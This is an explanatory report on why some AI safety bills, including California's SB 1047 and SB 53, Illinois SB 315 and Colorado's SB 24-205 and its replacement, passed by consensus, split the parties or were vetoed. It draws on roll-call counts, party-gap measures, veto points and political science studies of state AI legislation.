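# Why some AI safety bills pass by consensus while others polarize or get vetoed

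## The laws compared and how their votes are measured

Since 2024, legislatures in Europe, Asia and the United States have passed the first broad laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some met almost no opposition. Others split the parties, and Colorado replaced one before its duties applied. A large majority does not guarantee that a bill becomes law, as two American bills on the same subject show.

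In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that the state Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Illinois later took up SB 315, also on frontier models. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, records a House vote of 110–0 (*IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

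The Illinois law is stricter than any earlier state frontier law but milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes beyond the frontier laws of California and New York by making large developers, the companies that build the models, pay for a yearly audit in which an outside firm checks whether they follow their own published safety rules. SB 1047 also required a yearly audit. In addition, it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). This difference in strictness explains part of the contrast in outcomes, but it does not explain why an audit duty that was part of a vetoed bill in 2024 drew no opposing vote in the Illinois House in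 2026.

### Three outcomes

News reports on AI bills often conflate consensus passage, party-split votes and vetoes. A bill passes by consensus when most members of every major party or bloc vote yes. In a party-split vote, most of one party votes yes and most of the other votes no. A veto is one official's rejection of a bill after the legislature has passed it, and it can follow either kind of vote.

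A large majority is easiest to mistake for bipartisan support where one party dominates. Democrats held more than three quarters of the California Assembly in 2024, so a bill could pass there by three to one with hardly any Republican support. Only a count by party can show whether both parties supported a bill.

The vote to count must also be chosen carefully, since a single bill can go through a dozen roll calls. On 8 May 2024 the Colorado Senate voted twice on SB 24-205, the state's first AI law. LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) lists a 35–0 vote to accept the House's amendments and a 28–7 vote to pass the amended bill. Counting only the first would make support for the bill look unanimous. Early counts can also be misleading. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a floor analysis of SB 53, the bill Wiener returned with in 2025, gives the Assembly vote as 45–7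 and notes that no roll call was available yet. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final count as 59–7.

The table gives the last vote on the bill itself in each chamber. The 48–16 count for SB 1047 matches the name-by-name record in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), and the counts for Colorado's second law, SB 26-189, match the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Korean figure is second-hand, because Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* takes it from a privacy lawyer rather than from the National Assembly's record.

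| Law | Final votes | Outcome | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament 523–46, 13 March 2024; Council of member states approved, 21 May 2024 | Enacted | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | House 41–22 and Senate 28–7, 8 May 2024 | Governor signed, 17 May 2024 | Replaced before its duties applied |
| California SB 1047 | Assembly 48–16, 28 August 2024; Senate 30–9 | Governor vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
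| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 260 of 264 in favor, December 2024 | Enacted, January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Both houses approved, final vote May 2025 | Enacted | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Both houses approved, June 2025 | Governor signed, December 2025 | Enacted |
| California SB 53 | Assembly 59–7, 12 September 2025; Senate 29–8, 13 September 2025 | Governor signed, 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
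| Colorado SB 26-189 | House 57–6, 9 May 2026; Senate 34–1, 12 May 2026 | Governor signed, May 2026 | Duties start January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senate 52–5, 21 May 2026; House 110–0, 27 May 2026 | Governor signed, 6 July 2026 | Most duties start 1 January 2027 |

### The party gap

The party gap measures how divided the parties are over a bill in a two-party legislature. It is the share of one party voting yes minus the share of the other party voting yes, in percentage points. Suppose a chamber has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans. If 57 Democrats and 10 Republicans vote yes, the bill passes 67–33 with support from 95 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans, a gap of 70 points. If 40 Democrats and 27 Republicans vote yes, the bill also passes 67–33, but about two thirds of each party supports it and the gap is under one point.

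Colorado's 2024 law had a wide gap between the parties in the House. Democrats voted 39 to 6 in favor and Republicans 16 to 2 against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). That is 87 percent of voting Democrats in favor and 11 percent of voting Republicans, a gap of 76 points. The gap on its 2026 replacement must have been much smaller. The House Republican caucus has a little over twenty members, so even if all six votes against the replacement came from Republicans, most of the caucus voted for it.

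SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, passed the Assembly with the support of three quarters of those voting, but the vote split by party. This puts the bill nearer to the first Colorado law than its totals suggest. The Assembly's journal lists members' names without their parties. Adding the parties gives 46 Democrats and 2 Republicans in favor, with 7 Democrats and 9 Republicans against, a gap of 69 points between the parties' rates of support.

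The party gap averages over each party, so it mostly misses disagreement within each one. Seven Democrats in the Assembly voted against a fellow Democrat's bill, and when a Democratic governor vetoed it, two prominent Democrats in the US Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, welcomed the decision, Bustamante reports. If both parties split evenly, the gap is zero, even though the vote is not a consensus.

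Abstentions are a bigger problem, above all in California. A bill there needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no and exposes the member less. SB 1047's first Senate vote was nearly unanimous among those voting, at 32–1, but LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows that seven of the 40 senators did not vote. When the amended bill came back in August, nine senators voted no. In the Assembly, 77 members answered the roll on the morning of 28 August, but only 64 voted on SB 1047. Measured over all sitting members instead of those voting, the bill's Assembly gap falls from 69 points to 62.

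A final vote also doesn't show what the sponsors gave up to win it. In August 2024, after advice from industry, Wiener removed from SB 1047 a proposed new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury. The European Union's AI Act also involved a compromise, over the computing threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that the threshold was reportedly a midpoint between figures ten times lower and ten times higher, which the Parliament and the Commission had pressed for. Amendments can also lose votes. SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0 in May 2025, and after changes in the Assembly it passed again by 29–8. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier text.

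For the European Union, South Korea and Japan, the workable test of consensus is whether most members of each major bloc voted yes. Measuring the gap between two parties does not suit parliaments with many parties.

### Who can stop a bill

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a bill. The systems compared here have veto points at different stages, which affects what we can infer from a final vote.

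In the European Union, the Commission, which is the executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, must then agree on the same text for it to become law. The Council decides most such laws by qualified majority: at least 15 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35 percent of the population can therefore block a law. Because either body can refuse, negotiators settle the text before the formal votes. They reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, more than three months before the Parliament's 523–46 vote, so most of the risk of failure had passed by the time of that vote.

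South Korea's president has 15 days to promulgate a bill or return it to the National Assembly, which can override a veto with two thirds of the votes cast if a majority of members attend. The AI Basic Act passed with 260 of 264 members in favor, more than enough to override a veto. An acting president held the veto power at the time because the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol after he declared martial law. The lawyer whom Andrews quotes still saw no reason to expect a veto, because all parties supported the law.

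Japan's executive cannot veto a bill after it passes. The cabinet submits most of the bills that become law, and the ruling parties normally approve a draft before the cabinet adopts it. Bills the government dislikes seldom reach a vote, so wide margins in the Diet, the national parliament, are less surprising. In spring 2025, however, the governing coalition lacked a majority in the lower house, so a united opposition could have blocked the AI Promotion Act.

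In American states, committee chairs and chamber leaders can hold a bill back, and the governor can veto it after both chambers have passed it. Legislators can override a veto only with a supermajority, which is two thirds of each chamber in California and three fifths in Illinois. SB 1047 won 30 votes in the California Senate, where an override takes 27, but only 48 in the Assembly, where it takes 54. SB 315 passed both Illinois chambers with well over three fifths, so Pritzker had less power over it than Newsom had over SB 1047, at least if its supporters would have voted the same way on an override. Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption.

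### Frontier models and high-risk systems

The laws in the table also regulate different things. One group covers frontier models and places duties on developers because of what a model might be able to do, whoever uses it. California's SB 53 is typical. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, says it is aimed at "catastrophic risks", incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue must write safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

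Colorado's laws regulate AI systems by how they are used. A high-risk system is one used where errors do serious harm, such as hiring, lending or medical care, and it may run on an ordinary model. The duties also fall on deployers, the companies and agencies that use a system on people. Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk artificial intelligence systems"; its replacement is narrower and covers automated decision-making technology, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains. The replacement also reduces the duties. Under the old law, companies would have had to disclose how a system helps decide who gets a job or a loan. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that under the new one they need only tell people that they are using such a system and offer an appeal.

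A frontier law with a high revenue threshold burdens a handful of very large companies, while a high-risk-system law can reach banks, hospitals, landlords, employers and the state's own agencies, all of which have a reason to call their legislators. Newsom in effect faulted SB 1047, a frontier bill, for not being a high-risk-system law when he objected that it imposed strict standards on large models regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

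The EU AI Act puts one set of duties on high-risk uses of AI and another on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training). South Korea's law also has rules for "high-impact" uses and for very large models. Japan's is a looser framework law that sets goals, provides for bodies and plans, and leaves much of the detail to later rules.

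### Five candidate explanations

Five explanations might account for why some of these bills passed by consensus while others lacked consensus or did not become law. More than one can be true.

1. Framing, the choice of which problem a bill is said to solve, decides who feels obliged to oppose it: discrimination may divide the parties where catastrophe, child safety or competitiveness does not.
2. Industry lobbying sinks bills when companies oppose them together and fails when the companies disagree or prefer one clear rule to many.
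3. Promotion provisions, the parts of a law that support AI with research money, public computing or room for supervised trials, win votes that safety duties alone would lose.
4. Party lines matter most when a bill touches a quarrel the parties already have, such as how far the state should regulate business.
5. Veto points decide the outcome whatever the majority, because one governor can undo what two chambers have agreed.

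None of these factors explains much alone. SB 1047 and SB 315 were both presented as protection against catastrophe, but the first was vetoed and the second was signed, so framing can't be the whole explanation. SB 1047 was vetoed even though it also had a promotion provision, a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. Colorado comes closer to a controlled comparison. Wilson (2026), in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*, notes that the same senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the 2024 law and its replacement, and Governor Jared Polis signed both. The most visible change was in the policy tool, the kind of duty the law imposes, and support in the House rose from 41 votes to 57. But two years of lobbying, an election and a much more capable generation of AI also came between the votes.

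## What studies of state legislatures show about party conflict over AI

Any two bills differ in several ways at once, so political scientists have compared larger numbers of them. They find that Democrats and Republicans divide most over bills about discrimination and over duties that give the state a larger role. The parties divide much less over telling people that an AI system is in use, setting up study groups or spending money on AI. But most of the evidence about votes comes from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when there were fewer AI bills and they were usually more modest.

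### Roll-call votes from 2019 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected votes on state AI bills. They started with the National Conference of State Legislatures' database, which listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022. States enacted only 27 of them. The researchers found 32 roll-call votes on final passage, all from 2019 to 2022.

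They used a version of the Rice index, a measure from the 1920s, to see whether AI divided the parties more than other subjects did. They calculated each party's margin, the share voting yes minus the share voting no, then subtracted one margin from the other and halved the result. If 90 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans vote yes and the rest vote no, the margins are +80 and −20 points. Half of the 100-point difference is 50, which is also the party gap (90 minus 40).

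The formula in the published article instead drops any minus sign from each party's margin before subtracting, so a pure party-line vote would score zero, the same as a unanimous one. This is probably a misprint, because Parinandi and colleagues describe the index as a measure of how differently the parties vote. If they calculated it as printed, their trend over time would mean something else.

Over the whole period, AI votes divided the parties no more than other votes did. Parinandi and colleagues estimate the difference at −0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.05. But party division rose faster on AI votes than on others, by 0.079 a year on the same scale, with a standard error of 0.040, which is barely statistically significant by the usual test. By the last year, the average AI vote divided the parties more than the average vote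 on all subjects. With 32 roll calls in four years, a few contentious bills could produce such a rise, and the researchers offer no strong theory to explain it and make no causal claim.

They then sorted the bills into two groups, with two people reading each bill independently. A bill counted as consumer protection if it sought to protect the public from misuse of AI, banned discrimination by AI or promoted equal opportunity. Most bills in the other group aimed to promote economic development. For example, Colorado's rules on facial recognition by public agencies counted as consumer protection, while a Utah partnership between universities and companies went into the other group. The table shows the estimated change in the probability of a yes vote after controlling for each state's economic and political conditions, with standard errors in brackets.

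| | Consumer protection bills | Other AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 1,710 | 1,293 |
| Being a Republican | −0.158 (0.029) | +0.018 (0.028) |
| One point more conservative, on a scale from about −3 to 3 | −0.085 (0.012) | −0.017 (0.013) |
| Sitting on a committee that handled the bill | +0.044 (0.022) | +0.032 (0.022) |

On consumer protection bills, being a Republican lowered the predicted chance of a yes vote from 99.8 to 84 percent. The full gap between the parties is larger, because the model measures the effect of ideology separately. A two-point difference on the ideology scale changes the predicted chance by a further 17 percentage points. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

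Average conflict could also have risen simply because the mix of bills changed, even if the parties' attitudes to each kind of bill stayed the same. In the researchers' list, consumer protection bills were 7 of the 14 in 2019 and 6 of the 7 in 2022.

The results give only weak support to the idea that provisions promoting AI win Republican votes. The gap between the parties disappeared on development bills, but there is no sign that Republicans backed these bills more than Democrats did, as they should have if they were especially eager to help the AI industry. The study compares separate bills, so it does not test a law that combines support for AI with safety duties.

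The sample is also concentrated in a few states. California and Illinois account for 17 of the 33 entries in the bill list (which includes one New Jersey bill twice), and all 18 consumer protection bills come from seven states. The consumer protection category ranges from an Illinois task force on the future of work to two Washington State operating budgets, and legislators have many reasons besides AI to support or oppose a budget. Leaders also rarely bring a bill to a final vote unless they expect it to pass, so the sample misses bills that failed earlier because of party conflict.

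Party mattered less to whether a state adopted any AI law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt one, but the estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither the governor's party nor the legislature's average ideology made a clear difference. High unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer AI laws. The researchers suggest this may be because legislators did not want to seem careless about jobs. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi himself called the study "already dated". He said that both parties now saw AI as an area for investment, and that many Democrats had become hesitant to regulate it.

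### Four triggers of party conflict

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied hearings and floor debates on AI bills from 2019 to 2022 to see how a new subject becomes partisan, which votes alone can't show. They also surveyed state legislators. The paper proposes four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or of the debate around it that can set off or avert conflict between the parties.

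One trigger of party conflict is how a bill frames the problem. A bill about racial bias raises an existing disagreement between the parties over racial justice, whereas legislators have no party position to follow on a new problem, such as software whose workings nobody can inspect. The choice of policy tool can also trigger conflict, because Republicans tend to accept a duty to notify people but resist formal regulation and new government capacity.

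Stakeholders also affect party conflict. When business groups testify on one side and civil rights groups on the other, legislators can follow their usual allies, whereas both parties are willing to hear academics on specific questions. The remaining trigger is the bill's policy area. Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for a policy area together with its regular interest groups and preferred solutions. Criminal justice and insurance are examples, and each has its own history of party conflict.

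Since AI touches many subjects, a sponsor has some choice about which policy area a bill falls under. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing a new issue in whichever area offers the least resistance. This changes what the bill appears to be about, unlike venue shopping, in which advocates look for the institution most likely to favor them. A bill on software in the courts, for example, can be presented as a criminal justice bill or as a bill on how government uses technology.

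This scheme includes framing, lobbying and existing party lines, but not veto points, because the researchers studied only bills that became law.

### Four bills in three states

Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 dealt with pretrial risk assessment tools, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free of bias. Supporters who warned of racial bias at the committee hearing met strong resistance. One Republican legislator denied that any racial bias existed, and a representative of defense attorneys said that the real unfairness was in the existing bail system and that the bill would make that system harder to reform.

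Representative Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then changed his argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly left committee, an amendment removed the requirement to prove that the tools were free from bias. The amended bill still required the tools to be open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets, and the legislature passed it unanimously. Parinandi and colleagues describe the Idaho law as a ban on algorithmic bias, which doesn't reflect the amendment.

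Business supported this regulation. The American Bail Coalition represents companies that insure bail, which lose income when courts release defendants without bail. Its director helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that Republicans may favor regulation when AI threatens an established industry. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. This testimony interested some of the bill's earlier opponents and helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government's use of AI.

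The Idaho case cannot show which of these changes mattered most, because removing the requirement to prove fairness altered the framing and the duty at the same time, and a well-organized industry backed the bill throughout.

Illinois bills on AI in hiring placed greater duties on employers over time. HB 2557 of 2019 required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The Chamber of Commerce registered its support, and Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, praised the bill on the floor as a "personal protection bill". It passed with support from both parties. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone might not prevent discrimination and might give employers cover for using the software.

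HB 53 added a reporting duty in 2021. Employers that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state. The bill had no enforcement provisions, and another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Their opposition fits the theory, but the loss of Republican support was modest. Its cause is also uncertain, because a duty to report by race changes the framing as well as the policy tool.

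Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, and the stricter one divided the parties less. The less strict law, SB 21-169 of 2021, passed on a party-line vote. It prohibited insurers from using algorithms that discriminate and required them to test their systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it, and no academic testified.

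In 2022, SB 22-113 paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to design permanent ones. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Users of the technology disagreed. A representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause, while the head of an information-sharing consortium said that facial recognition could improve public safety.

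The party votes in Colorado were the opposite of what the strictness of each law's duties would predict. A more likely explanation is whom each law burdened. The 2021 law put duties on an established private industry with experienced lobbyists, while the 2022 law restricted public agencies and, among businesses, mainly affected a young software industry. Jacobson and colleagues add that covering schools as well as police moved the 2022 bill away from the usual disputes over crime. They interpret this as subsystem shopping, but cite no statement from the sponsors that this was why schools were included.

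Agreement between the parties on mild duties may also hide disagreement about stricter ones. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans accept notice requirements because notice implies that using AI is acceptable and may prevent stricter rules, while Democrats accept them as a first step toward those rules. If so, a unanimous vote for a notice law is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on an audit or a ban.

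### What officials say in surveys

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Ninety-six percent of respondents wanted careful management of AI, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating it now than to wait. The parties did not differ significantly on whether to start now, but they differed more over how to regulate AI and over some of its uses.

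| Percent of respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| See AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70 | 61 |
| Want formal government regulation of AI | 67 | 38 |
| See more risk than benefit in police use | 51 | 18 |
| See more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| See more risk than benefit in automating labor | 30 | 18 |
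| See more risk than benefit in personalized recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| See more risk than benefit in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |

Most of the Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted some government role. Fifty-three percent preferred monitoring and incentives, and only 8 percent wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to support legislation to increase government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Only 45 percent of all respondents would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, but support did not differ significantly by party. Risk assessments burden companies more than notice requirements do, so burden alone does not explain which policies are easy or hard for the parties to agree on.

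The widest gaps concern the police and the military, where party positions predate AI. The wording of the policing question may have widened the gap on that issue. Legislators were told that civil rights groups and some researchers believe AI policing systems increase arrests in minority neighborhoods, and Jacobson and colleagues identify a focus on race as a trigger for party division.

About 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, none of them from California or Texas. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, the true gap between the parties on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, even if the people who replied were typical of their parties.

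*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, found similar party differences among local officials. It covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In 2022, 75 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the figures were 84 and 68 percent. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, mainly because Republican support rose.

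This result may still be consistent with the rise in partisan voting up to 2022, because the question did not mention a particular duty or regulator, and officials who agree that government should act can still oppose a specific bill. Hatz and colleagues found that the parties held similar views on most of AI's likely effects but differed more over policy, with Democrats supporting a wider range of measures. Across the whole sample, 80 percent favored stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent favored rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Only 52 percent favored auditing hiring systems for bias, the subject closest to the bills that split legislatures.

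Parties elsewhere divide along similar lines. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied speeches about AI and work from 33 parliaments. They found that the mainstream and radical right favored unrestricted support for the technology, while the radical left was most clearly in favor of restricting it.

### Counts of bills and laws since 2023

For the years after ChatGPT's release, researchers have mostly counted bills and laws instead of analyzing votes. Their totals depend heavily on what they count as an AI bill. For 2025, MultiState found 1,136 bills and 136 laws by late November, while researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, worked with 386 bills. In all of these counts, most bills fail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) reports that about 9 percent of the bills it tracked were enacted, and that most of the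 new laws concerned government's own use of AI or state investment.

In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Brookings researchers Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills into three themes. By October 2025, states had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6 percent) and 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest passage rate. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills do well because they mostly build institutions, which few legislators object to on principle. Protective bills raise questions of fairness, and in health care, for instance, they set patients against insurers.

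That ranking resembles the division Parinandi and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence of party conflict, because a bill can fail when its sponsor loses interest or the session ends. Many of these bills were still pending, including 80 percent of those on transparency, and some may have passed since.

Rich Democratic-leaning states introduce many AI bills but often fail to pass them. A companion study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most. The study of passage found four combinations of conditions associated with bills not passing, one of which was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. The researchers suggest that such states are often home to technology companies powerful enough to stall regulation.

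This account of lobbying is plausible, but Denford and colleagues did not test it. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. The conditions included income, education and party but no measure of lobbying. They also suggest that states with many bills have crowded agendas and more complicated proposals, so more bills stall.

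*How different states are approaching AI* (2025), the first study in the Brookings series, counted 173 bills sponsored by Democrats, 84 by Republicans and only three by both parties together. Joint sponsorship is far more common among the laws that states enacted. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found sponsors from both parties on 32 percent of the AI laws of 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted by 1 July 2026.

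The gap between about 1 percent and 32 percent suggests that support from both parties helps bills pass, but differences in counting may explain much of it. When Brennen counts only primary sponsors, the shares fall to 11 and 7 percent. Legislators also often sign on to a bill once it looks likely to pass. Sponsorship is a poor proxy for votes, since most Republicans may still vote for a bill that only Democrats sponsor.

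In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws related to AI from 2023 to 2025 and saw broad agreement in them. Only 33 of the laws, in 12 states, placed duties specifically on developers or deployers. Many more covered deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people (82 laws in 38 states), or government use, including committees and task forces (85 laws in 34 states). Neither party controls as many as 38 legislatures, so the deepfake laws, at least, must have had support in states run by each.

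Hayden infers from these laws that Americans largely agree on how to govern AI. He concedes that enactment also reflects lobbying and need not match voters' exact preferences. A list of laws also leaves out every bill on which the parties deadlocked. If legislatures pass deepfake bills easily and block discrimination bills, the list will look like consensus even if the parties are bitterly divided over discrimination.

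Brennen's figures for 2026 show that laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have spread across party lines. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed such laws. By July 2026, six more states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had passed these or similar laws. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, both pushed for limits on children's use of chatbots. The parties still differ on methods, and bills with Republican support more often require strong age checks and parental oversight.

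Brennen writes that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost completely collapsed over the same months. The clearest case was Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law. The research on framing would predict that child safety laws would spread more easily than discrimination laws, as they did. Pressure from the White House may have contributed to the difference, since President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

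Bills on frontier models fit this pattern less closely. By July 2026, only legislatures under Democratic control had passed broad safety laws for these models, which makes the issue look partisan, but every Republican who voted on SB 315 in the Illinois House supported it.

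## Colorado: a discrimination law passed, delayed and replaced

The retreat from broad laws against algorithmic discrimination began in Colorado, the first state to pass one. The legislature adopted SB 24-205 in May 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before its requirements would have taken effect. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, sponsored both the original law and its replacement, so comparing them shows fairly directly what he had to give up.

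### What the first law required

SB 24-205 aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about someone or are a substantial factor in one. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a protected group. The word "impact" extended the definition to software that turns away more members of one group, even if nobody intended it to. The definition excluded systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

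The law required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable discrimination. Because that standard is flexible, the law also listed specific duties. A company that met them would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the duties.

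If a hospital had bought software to screen job applicants, the developer would have had to give the hospital the documents it needed to assess the software, and to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the developer learned that the software had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. The hospital would have had to run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment and review the software every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system, let them correct wrong data and let rejected applicants appeal, to a human if technically feasible. It would have had to publish a statement about the systems it used and report any discrimination it found.

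Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, puts the possible penalty at $20,000 per violation. Insurers already subject to the state's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks examined by regulators with comparable standards.

### Few defenders in 2024

Only one of the 17 witnesses at a House committee hearing on 4 May 2024 testified in support of the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). Eleven asked for amendments, including representatives of hospitals, bankers, property insurers, technology companies and the governor's own information technology office. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, both opposed the bill. The unions later complained that the replacement was too weak, so they probably opposed the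 original because they wanted stricter rules.

The bill nevertheless passed four days after that hearing. The parties were 76 points apart in the House vote but less divided in the Senate. The first row below comes from the names in Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill*. The last row combines the Senate's 23 Democratic and 12 Republican seats with a report in The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) that one Democrat and six Republicans voted no.

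| Vote on SB 24-205 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 3 May 2024 | 18–4 | 5–7 | 40 points |
| House, 8 May 2024 | 39–6 | 2–16 | 76 points |
| Senate, final text, 8 May 2024 | 22–1 | 6–6 | 46 points |

One more Republican senator would have made the last of these a consensus vote.

Rodriguez and a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, had worked on identical bills, which they hoped would be a model for other states. But as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's version. Governor Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force. He refused, and industry groups including the Consumer Technology Association then asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

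Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". In his letter to lawmakers, he praised its aim of preventing discrimination but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to the prospect of a different AI law in every state. He asked the legislature and the industry to fine-tune the law before it took effect in February 2026, and hoped that Congress would act first. Opponents therefore had 21 months to change a law that the governor himself had said needed changing.

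### Two years of failed repairs

Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser soon signed a joint letter promising to revise the law (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Weiser's office had told legislators in 2024 that the bill had too few safeguards. But on 5 May 2025 he and Polis joined Denver's mayor, a US senator and two members of Congress, all of them Democrats, in asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. The legislature ended its regular session that month without revising or delaying the law.

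Polis then called a special session for August. Lawmakers announced a deal, but lobbyists killed it within half a day, according to *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), a Denver Post report carried by the Miami Herald. The legislature could agree only to move the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Weiser had said publicly in August that the law was "really problematic" and that a year of effort had not fixed it.

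The same report describes the groups with enough influence to block a deal: technology and business associations, local venture capitalists, AI firms, hospitals, schools, and consumer and progressive organizations. Their interests conflicted, so a concession to one group could lose the support of another. Start-ups and their investors disliked the impact assessments most. School districts that were only experimenting with AI might have had to handle appeals. Unions and consumer advocates wanted to keep the checks on discrimination, and some wanted individuals to be able to sue. Business leaders fought hard against that right to sue, which would also have given trial lawyers a stake in the law. Developers and deployers had opposing interests over which of them should pay when a system discriminated.

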